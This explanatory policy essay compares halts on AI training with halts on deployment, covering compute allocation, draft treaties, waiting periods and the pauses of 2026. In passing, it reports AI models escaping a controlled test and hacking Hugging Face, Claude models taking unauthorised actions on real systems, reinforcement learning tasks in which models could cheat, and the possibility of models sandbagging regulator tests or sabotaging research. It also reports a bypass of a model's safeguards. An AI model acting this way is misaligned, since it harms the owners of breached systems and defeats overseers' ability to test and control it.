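# Halting AI training and halting AI deployment: what each does to risk

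## How a frontier AI model is made, released and used

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones. Most are large language models, which read and write text and, with suitable software, can also operate a computer. People who want to slow AI down can call for a training halt, which would end the making of models more capable than those that exist, or a deployment halt, which would end the use of models that companies have already trained. Which activities each halt would affect depends on how models are made, released and used.

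At each stage, it helps to ask what the developer's computing power is used for and whether the model's weights change. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. They work like the sliders on a mixing desk, which a sound engineer adjusts during rehearsal. If nobody moves the sliders afterwards, the desk treats every song the same way. A frontier model has vastly more weights than a desk has sliders, and a training program sets them.

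### From small experiments to a tested model

Work on a new model starts with researchers training many small models that nobody outside the company will ever use. Each has a different design or mix of data, and the researchers look for choices that keep improving results as models get larger. At Anthropic, the Science of Scaling team does this work to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the computing power, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an account of a conversation with the team's leader, Ted Moskovitz. Each of these short training jobs changes the weights of its own small model, but the large model does not exist yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, so "training" at a frontier developer covers far more than the one large run that makes the news.

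That big run is pretraining, the first and usually the largest training stage. The developer gathers an enormous body of text and other data and cuts the text into tokens, the short pieces that a language model reads and writes. A token is often a whole word but can be part of a word or a punctuation mark, so "milk, eggs, bread" is about five tokens. The model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 20% gives a penalty of about 1.6, and 90% gives about 0.1. The program works out which way each weight would have to move to shrink the penalty, moves them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch of text. Pretraining repeats this step an enormous number of times across a large cluster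 of chips, and the weights change throughout.

Whether such a run counts as large depends on the year. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. It also estimates that one million H100s could handle dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

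A newly pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Further training improves its ability to follow instructions by changing the weights again. In fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning uses computing power both to produce the attempts and to update the weights.

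One pretrained model can go through several rounds of post-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares the process to a Formula 1 season, in which the best teams gain more by improving aerodynamics and systems during the year than they do from one year's chassis to the next. In the essay's first-hand example, the team behind OLMoE Instruct, an openly published model, raised its average evaluation score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining untouched. It also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came after pretraining. These examples date from around early 2025, and one is a single team's score on tests it chose itself, but they explain why a company can release several noticeably better models without repeating the large pretraining run.

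After training, the developer tests the model by running it on thousands of questions and longer pieces of work. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference, and it does not change the model's weights. Asking a chatbot what to cook with leftover rice is also inference, but it takes the chips only a few seconds. Each time Anthropic releases a model, for example, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the original correctness checks. Outside evaluators test models too. METR, an independent organisation, measures how long a task a model can complete. It put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

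A model may do poorly on a test because it cannot do the task or because the testers asked badly. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the full capability its weights allow. Testers give the model better instructions, useful tools and more tokens to think with. This can improve its results without changing its weights, just as a pupil may solve an exam problem once a teacher rewords the question and provides scrap paper.

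The word also has a wider use. Interconnects applies it to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on the theory that these mostly draw out abilities left latent by pretraining. The rival theory is that such training teaches new skills, and its supporters can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, where performance improved with up to 14.3 million training instructions. Interconnects argues that a few thousand reinforcement learning problems can now do better than those millions of worked examples, but grants that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new. Under either theory, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's weights, unlike rewording a question.

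If testing reveals a fault, the developer can train the model further. This changes the weights, so the developer has to repeat some of the tests.

### Use inside the company, then outside

A company's own staff are usually the first to use its new model. Mythos Preview, for example, appears twice on Anthropic's charts of its own engineering output, first as a version with "internal access" and later as a released model. This staff use is inference, which does not change the model's weights.

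Much of that use goes beyond typing questions into a chat window. Staff run the model as an agent, which means that it works through a task in many steps and acts on a computer as it goes. For that it needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. Take someone who wants a train ticket. The model alone can only write text about trains. The scaffold opens the booking site, shows the model the timetable, carries out the click that the model proposes, and returns the next page. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as exactly this pairing of a model with a scaffold, or "harness" in their vocabulary, and break the harness into six jobs. In the case of the ticket, these are:

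- observation: turning the booking page into something the model can read
- context: choosing which earlier steps stay in front of the model
- control: deciding when to call the model again and when to stop
- action: limiting what it may click or buy
- state: storing the passenger's details and the half-finished booking
- verification and governance: checking that the date is right before any money moves

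A better scaffold can improve results without changing the model. Guo and colleagues give the example of SWE-agent, an early programming agent. Its builders kept the same model but redesigned its interface with the computer, which substantially raised the score on SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports from software projects.

AI developers now use a good deal of inference to run agents of this kind internally. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of figures on its own operations. About 30,000 agents were active at once on its busiest internal platform in August, according to a Korean-language summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. Some of these agents do AI research. In one project that Anthropic described in *When AI builds itself*, agents spent 800 cumulative hours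 on an open problem in AI safety and used roughly $18,000 of computing, or a little over $22 an hour.

After internal use, a developer may try a limited release, giving the model to selected outsiders first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, where partner organisations used the model to look for security holes in important software. In the first weeks it found more than ten thousand rated high or critical in severity. The general release that follows is sometimes of a different model. Anthropic, for example, later released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Once a model is on general sale, the developer uses computing power to answer customers and to run safeguard classifiers, smaller programs that monitor the traffic for misuse.

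Outside customers also build scaffolds, connecting the model to their own files, databases and programs. This work partly determines what the model can do for them, but it doesn't change the weights. When the developer trains the model further, it normally sells the result as a new version and keeps the old one available for a while.

Customers are slow to leave older models. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a breakdown of July 2026 spending on ten Claude models by companies that use the payment card firm Ramp. Opus 4.8 took 28%, Fable 5 only 8%, and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model the previous November, still took 0.7%. Opus 5 took 3.5%, but it had been on sale for only the last week of the month. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's secondhand summary of an interview, reports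 Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that even consumers switch as soon as a new Opus appears. Rao may be right about consumers, but Ramp's customers are businesses, and a business that has built a working product on one model has reasons to keep using it.

### One stock of chips, several jobs

Much the same chips can train models, serve customers, run experiments and run the agents that launch those experiments. A cluster that trains a model this month can do any of the other work next month, so managers frequently decide how to divide the chips among these uses.

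Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish a breakdown of how they use their chips every two weeks or so, and their categories are a good guide to what the chips do. Some chips serve customers, and others run safeguard classifiers. Internal inference covers evaluations, the company's own coding agents, and the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning, so some inference is part of training. Research and development is split into work that makes models more capable and work that has little such effect. Some chips sit idle as spares, during breakdowns, or in new racks that nobody has switched on. Dean and Larsen also count separately the customer traffic that the developer later trains on, since it can affect the weights of a later model. Their example uses made-up figures of 64% for capabilities research, 19% for customers,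 another 2% for customer traffic that is later used in training, 4% each for classifiers and other research, and 7% idle.

The available figures give only a broad split between research and serving customers. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing put its computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). For 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on inference (serving customers), which would put the customers' share at about 40%. That share may have fallen since, or the two sources may define the categories differently. In 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving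 about a billion users, after research had taken more the year before.

Any of these shares could soon be out of date because the totals are growing so fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

The large research share covers small experiments, data preparation and research agents as well as big training runs. Anthropic estimated in September that safety work took about 6% of the computing it spent on AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Published accounts conflict on a second figure from the same week, 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research computing that went on AI-driven research, while Park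 describes it as safety's share within the AI-driven part. If Park's account is right, the figure doesn't show how much of the research computing was AI-driven.

Anthropic has said it expects its numbers would shift if the leading developers coordinated on slowing down. It also called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

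Developers can move chips between these jobs only within limits. Rao has said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of computing for model development, even when that makes customers harder to serve. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cautions that the developer may have no operational control over those machines, and so no way to use them for research.

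If only the training steps stopped, the chips would stay on, the finished models would stay in use, and staff and their AI agents would keep working. What would still change during such a halt?

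## What a training halt stops

People have called for quite different kinds of training halt, and what would still change during one depends on what it covers. A rule would have to specify which activity must stop, the threshold at which it applies, and who must comply.

A training halt can be narrow or wide. The narrowest would stop only pretraining, so a company could keep improving its existing models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A wider halt would stop every large run that changes a model's weights. The widest would stop all capabilities research, meaning any research intended to make future models more capable, including small experiments and new methods worked out on paper.

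A training halt needs a threshold, because almost nobody wants to stop a student from training a tiny model to recognise birdsong. The threshold can limit computing, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication), or capability, measured for instance by a test score. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts, from the number of chips and the hours they will run, but cannot test a model that does not exist yet. However, people worry about capability, and two runs of the same size can produce models of very different ability.

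As for whom it binds, a halt can be one company's own decision, a national law or an international treaty.

### From an open letter to a draft treaty

The best-known call for a training halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It set the threshold by capability, asking all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. If the labs did not act quickly, it called for governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

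The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but not on AI development in general. It asked researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer, easier to interpret and more accurate, among other things. But a more accurate GPT-4 is in at least one sense a more powerful one, and the letter contained no test for distinguishing an improvement in accuracy from an increase in power. The labs did not pause, so nobody had to settle the question.

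Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, used numbers instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the building of AI far smarter than people until someone knows how to do it safely, even if that takes decades. Their draft treaty would start with the United States and China and aim to bind every country. Its limits are:

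- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** a ban on all new training runs.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP:** a ban on further training of any model that existed before the treaty.
- **Above 10²² FLOP but within those limits:** developers must submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** no approval.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ban's threshold. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft would therefore also require owners to keep any larger cluster in a monitored facility.

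Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also expect a fixed limit to weaken. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. After a little more than four years, a run at 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no approval, would match what a 10²⁴ run could do at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

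That is why the draft, unlike the 2023 letter, includes a research ban. It would restrict work on better general-purpose training methods, on ways to spread training across many small clusters, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would continue. The ban would be much harder to check than a limit on training runs, because ideas don't have the visible footprint or large power supply of a data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations, which they think is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

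Existing models would stay in use under the treaty. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. They wrote that if governments acted only after models could do so, the treaty would have to control inference as well as training.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Two developers have since stopped some of their own training. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four services OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened the security of its research systems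 and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

Immediately after the hack, OpenAI also paused inference with frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. Many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were waiting for a move to more secure systems. This part of the response was closer to a short internal deployment halt than to a training halt.

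The pause did not prevent rapid progress. On 3 September, sixteen days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it said came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI did not say which future model the paused run was for.

Anthropic's pause came after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company said it had paused its unreleased models' higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment here consists of a practice task, the computer system in which the model attempts it, and the checker that scores the result. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments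 were still waiting for human review or an updated monitor.

Press accounts made the pause sound broader than Anthropic's own description, which covers only the riskier environments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company "paused training of unreleased models". Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its environments for about a month in April. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, ranging from broken tasks to tasks in which a model could cheat. Some researchers moved temporarily from pretraining and reinforcement learning to security work.

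Neither company announced a halt to pretraining that summer, and neither set a limit in FLOP. Each bound only itself and chose what to pause and when to resume. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* noted that both were slowing parts of their work but neither was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. The two cases are good evidence that a developer can stop one kind of training for several weeks while the rest of the company carries on. Because so much other training continued, they are weak evidence of how much a complete training halt would slow progress.

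### Every chip for customers

A proposal from August 2026 comes closest to stopping all training while keeping deployment going. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out four options for the US government, the first of which is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference for outside customers, leaving any chip without a customer idle. The group sees this as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready, and thinks the government could impose it with almost no preparation.

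The main advantage of allowing AI chips only to serve outside customers is that nobody has to judge which training is dangerous. An auditor would only need to check whether the chips were serving outside customers, without counting the FLOP in a run or deciding whether an experiment was capabilities research. Anthropic used less than a third of its computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, so it would have to switch most of its chips to that work or shut them down.

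Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and small experiments would all end. Evaluations and the company's own AI agents would stop too, because they run on the same chips and have no outside customer. The rule meant to keep deployment going would therefore stop most internal deployment. Researchers could perhaps still buy access to a rival's model, since the rule applies to a company's own chips. Safety experiments would also stop. AI Futures Project would like to set some computing aside for them but warns that safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research. Its second option reserves 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research with published results. The remaining 5% would go to capabilities work, so progress would slow but not halt.

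AI Futures Project acknowledges two main gaps in a training halt. The first is that companies could generate training data before the pause, for example by having their best models produce millions of worked solutions, and train on it as soon as the pause ended. This presumably matters more the more warning companies get, since a law that takes a year to pass would leave them far more time to stockpile data than a sudden halt would.

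A training halt would also leave engineers free to keep finding ways to run existing models on fewer chips. These improvements would help customers during the halt and help training afterwards, since the same chips could then run more reinforcement learning attempts.

A developer could also cheat by having an outside company pay for inference, use it to generate and grade training data, and hand back the results. In the developer's accounts, this would look like ordinary sales. In its proposed rules on customer inference, AI Futures Project therefore asks companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to catch violations if the penalties were harsh, although auditors with wide access inside each company would be better.

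Checking that training has stopped would be harder between countries that do not trust each other. AI Futures Project suggests that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its chips. Scher and colleagues describe a less drastic option, which is to connect chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so slow cables would allow inference but prevent large-scale training.

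### Four hard cases

The differences between these proposals are clearest at the edges, where an activity improves models without looking like a new frontier training run.

| Would the halt stop it? | Future of Life Institute | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on an old base model | Only if the result is more powerful than GPT-4 | Yes, above 10²³ FLOP | Yes |
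| Thousands of small experiments | No | Not by computing, but the research ban may apply | Yes |
| A small model that learns from a large model's answers | Only if the result is more powerful than GPT-4 | Not if the run is small | Yes |
| Saving user data for later training | No | No, until training begins | Yes, through the ban on using customer data |

A halt on pretraining alone would still allow reinforcement learning on old base models, which can add a good deal of capability. Scher and colleagues cap this kind of training at 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. They could not simply forbid people to use old models, because developers have already published the weights of many of them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. The cap applies to each run, so a developer might try a series of runs just under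 10²² FLOP, none of which needs approval. Someone would then have to decide whether a dozen short runs on the same model should count as one long run.

Small experiments can also add up. A thousand experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each use as much computing as one run at the 10²⁴ limit, and sixteen H100s could finish each of them in less than a day. The draft treaty counts a "large-scale hyperparameter search" as a training run. In such a search, researchers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. A coordinated search could therefore count towards the limit, but a thousand unrelated experiments would not, so the research ban would have to cover them.

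Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers to many questions. If the small model is no better than the large one, nobody has made a more capable model, and the halt has held in the strict sense. But a capability that once took a huge training run now takes only a small one. The small model's FLOP count also leaves out the computing used to train the large model and produce its answers. If the developer keeps only the correct answers, the small model may even become more reliable than the large one on some tasks.

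Saving user data changes no weights, so it doesn't break a training halt. But the developer of a popular model could collect useful training material for as long as the halt lasts, building a stockpile much like the one AI Futures Project worries about. A harder case would be a model that adjusted its own weights as it served customers. This would count as training under Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run, which covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, even though it would look like ordinary use to the customer. A model that only kept written notes about its users would not count, because its weights would stay the same.

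### Why computing thresholds catch less over time

Computing thresholds already exist in law, but they trigger extra duties, not bans. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that rules based on training compute depend on pretraining being the main source of progress. While it was, compute was convenient to regulate because researchers could roughly predict a model's performance from the size of its pretraining run, and only a few companies could afford the largest runs. By the start of 2025, however, bigger runs were reportedly bringing smaller improvements, which some researchers blamed on a shortage of good text. Companies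 were turning to reasoning models, which use more compute on each question, and to training data written by other models. A threshold that counts only pretraining compute does not capture these changes.

A model whose pretraining used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls just under the EU threshold. If reinforcement learning adds another 3 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on what regulators count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement about whether a threshold should cover pretraining alone or also later training and inference. Inference is the hardest to include because it continues after the model is finished and adds nothing to the training total.

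Part of Caputo's premise has not held up well. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, credits it to large investments in pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning and alignment, so pretraining was still producing gains in September 2026. Caputo did note that technical breakthroughs might make larger pretraining runs worthwhile again. The argument about thresholds still holds, because it requires only that a growing share of progress come from outside pretraining. The summer's pauses suggest how important reinforcement learning had become, since that was the training both companies chose to stop.

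Caputo suggests counting all the computing that goes into a model's development and deployment. Cloud companies would report any customer without authorisation whose inference on a model passed some threshold above the computing used to train it, and regulators could then investigate. Caputo acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because somebody would have to learn what customers were doing. The scheme could also fail if dangerous uses need no more computing than harmless ones. It would also extend regulation beyond training, since regulators would be watching how people use finished models.

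## What a deployment halt stops

A deployment halt stops inference, and how much depends on who is denied access to the model. The term can mean withholding a new model, withdrawing one that customers already use, limiting access to chosen partners, or barring a developer's own staff from using the model.

Withholding a new model disrupts customers the least, because they lose nothing they already have. Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, according to Constantin's *“I take responsibility”* (2026). A withheld model stays on the developer's computers, and staff can use it every day.

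Withdrawing a model is harder on customers, because a business that has built a product on it has to switch to another model or shut the product down. The longer a model has been on sale, the more such businesses there are likely to be.

Limiting access lets a few organisations use a model that the public cannot. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. In late June 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the US government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The chosen partners get most or all of the model's ability, so the effectiveness of the measure depends on which partners are chosen.

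A ban on internal use is the hardest of the four to see from outside. It would force staff to run their AI agents on an older model, whereas a ban on releases would leave those agents unchanged. Someone who wants to keep a hacking tool away from criminals and someone who wants to slow AI research could both call for a "deployment halt", but they would need different measures.

### How a developer takes a model back

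*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for handling models that turn out to be dangerous after release. The plan is based on how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. Tests before release can miss a danger, and a model can become more dangerous later, when customers connect it to new tools or find new uses for it.

The plan has four stages. Suppose a model turns out to be very good at writing fake emails from banks. In the preparation stage, before release, the developer decides what level of harm calls for action and warns its customers that it may cut them off. In the monitoring stage, it records how people use the model, and staff notice a burst of fake bank emails. In the execution stage, it chooses a response. In the recovery stage, it repairs the fault, restores the service and works out what it missed.

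*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists milder responses than shutting the model down: blocking particular users, capping how often anyone can call the model, removing a feature, and forbidding a type of use. In the bank example, a developer might combine two of these by blocking the accounts that sent the emails and limiting everyone else to a few hundred messages a day. O'Brien and colleagues also write that developers may hesitate to act because a withdrawal can hurt the company and its rivals may not do the same.

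The biggest withdrawal so far came in June 2026, in response to a government order. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

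The government was reacting to a report from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find software vulnerabilities and possibly exploit them. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that rival models such as GPT-5.5 shared it. It called the order disproportionate (Stan 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). On 30 June, after the government lifted its restrictions, Anthropic put Fable 5 back on general sale. It restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations that the government had approved.

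The episode is good evidence that a developer can switch off a model worldwide almost at once when the model runs on computers the developer controls. It is much weaker evidence about how much disruption withdrawing an established model would cause, because customers had used these two models for only three days.

The order did not cover training or stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models. Halting only outside customers' access could even speed up research for a while, since a developer can move the chips that were serving those customers to experiments and training runs.

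### Waiting periods and capability ceilings

Some proposals would stop only one internal use of a new model, which is improving later models. A waiting period does this for a set time after the new model finishes training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes that US law require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen.

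The waiting period is meant to slow a loop in which each model helps to build the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Operators push control rods into a nuclear reactor to slow the reaction without stopping it.

Suppose a company finishes a better model every four months. If it had to wait 60 days before using each new model for capabilities research, that research would go without the company's best model about half the time. With a 14-day wait, it would do so about 12% of the time. Staff could still use the new model for safety research or for answering customers, and they could continue capabilities research with the previous model. Because the previous model is usually only slightly less capable, Gould and Bostock expect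 a 60-day wait to delay far more powerful AI by months rather than years.

The rule would need to define a new model. Amodei's version for legislation applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model a little every few weeks might argue that no single step was significant. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement when estimating its effect, and called that assumption generous.

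Regulators would also have to define capabilities research. At the mundane end of the range Amodei describes, Anthropic has for years used its models to speed up the arithmetic on its chips and to write code that filters data. At the far end, a model would build its successor with no human involved. Amodei wants a line somewhere in between, but a waiting period that allowed all of the mundane work would also allow a good deal of help with the next model.

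A capability ceiling limits how capable a model used for AI research may be. AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a long waiting period that acts as a ceiling at any given moment. Under this rule, Anthropic's researchers could still have used Opus 4.5 in December 2026, because it was on sale a year earlier. They would have had to wait until about the summer of 2027 to use Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

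The ceiling could also be a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of how models do on many tests. Unlike the nine-month limit, which allows better models as time passes, a score limit stays fixed until somebody raises it. A score limit would also give companies a reason to make their models do badly on purpose when regulators test them. AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably catch this by training a model further on AI research tasks to see what it can really do.

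Under a ceiling, the public would get each model before the company's researchers could use it for AI research, the reverse of the usual order. AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage because society would have more time to respond. The ceiling would also delay the arrival of a model capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

Both rules are harder to check than a shutdown. To check a shutdown, auditors only have to confirm that nobody is running the model. If staff may use it for some purposes, auditors have to look at what the model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

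### Copies and hidden models

A developer cannot fully withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and those copies will keep working even if the developer deletes the original file. O'Brien and colleagues limit their plan to models that people use through a service the developer controls, because the developer could not enforce most of the restrictions on models with published weights.

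A government could still order cloud companies not to run a particular model. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues discuss computing as an additional point of control. Such an order would affect people who rent chips, but not people who own enough to run the model themselves. If a developer plans to publish a model, the only reliable way to halt its deployment is not to publish it.

Stolen weights present the same problem, except that the developer may not know about the theft. If it finds out and withdraws the model, its customers lose access while the thief keeps a working copy. That copy is also likely to be more dangerous, because safeguard classifiers are separate programs that would not come with the weights. Withholding a model from release does not solve this, since unreleased models can be stolen too. Better security helps, and so does a training halt, because it prevents the creation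 of new models that could be stolen.

A company could also use a model for its own work and never release it, in which case restrictions on sale would make no difference. Its research could speed up without outsiders knowing why. Only a rule about internal use would cover this use, and regulators could enforce that rule only if they knew the model existed. Amodei's proposed law would therefore require a risk assessment each time a company started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would also require companies to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

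### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its models' abilities far outpaced its safety research. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Nine months later, without a formal promise, the company used both kinds of halt at once.

The largest measure in Amodei's essay was a training delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend and value. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. It could go on longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest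 frontier model to address security*).

The company also restricted deployment:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for catching misuse.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further.
- It said that, as an experiment, it would not use any model that advances the frontier for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training.

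Much of Anthropic's work continued. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, found all the current models still on sale, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. According to a footnote in the essay, smaller-scale research also continued and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to alignment and security work, and it was now moving more than 100 others.

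Nolan's news article *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) confused the two pauses, opening with a pause on the next model's release when the six-week delay applied to pretraining. The release pause was a separate decision with its own condition for ending. Anthropic could start pretraining in January with the release pause still in force, or improve its classifiers and release a finished model while pretraining was still on hold.

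Opinions differed on how much the company had given up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. After Amodei's first essay, in September, Häggström had compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50. After the new essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. The 14 days are also much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require.

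One reader also questioned whether the training delay was real, asking in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be ready to spend the time on further training anyway. Another replied that an insider would surely expose such a public sham. The suspicion is hard for outsiders to test because companies keep their training schedules secret, but Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check.

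### Which lever each law pulls

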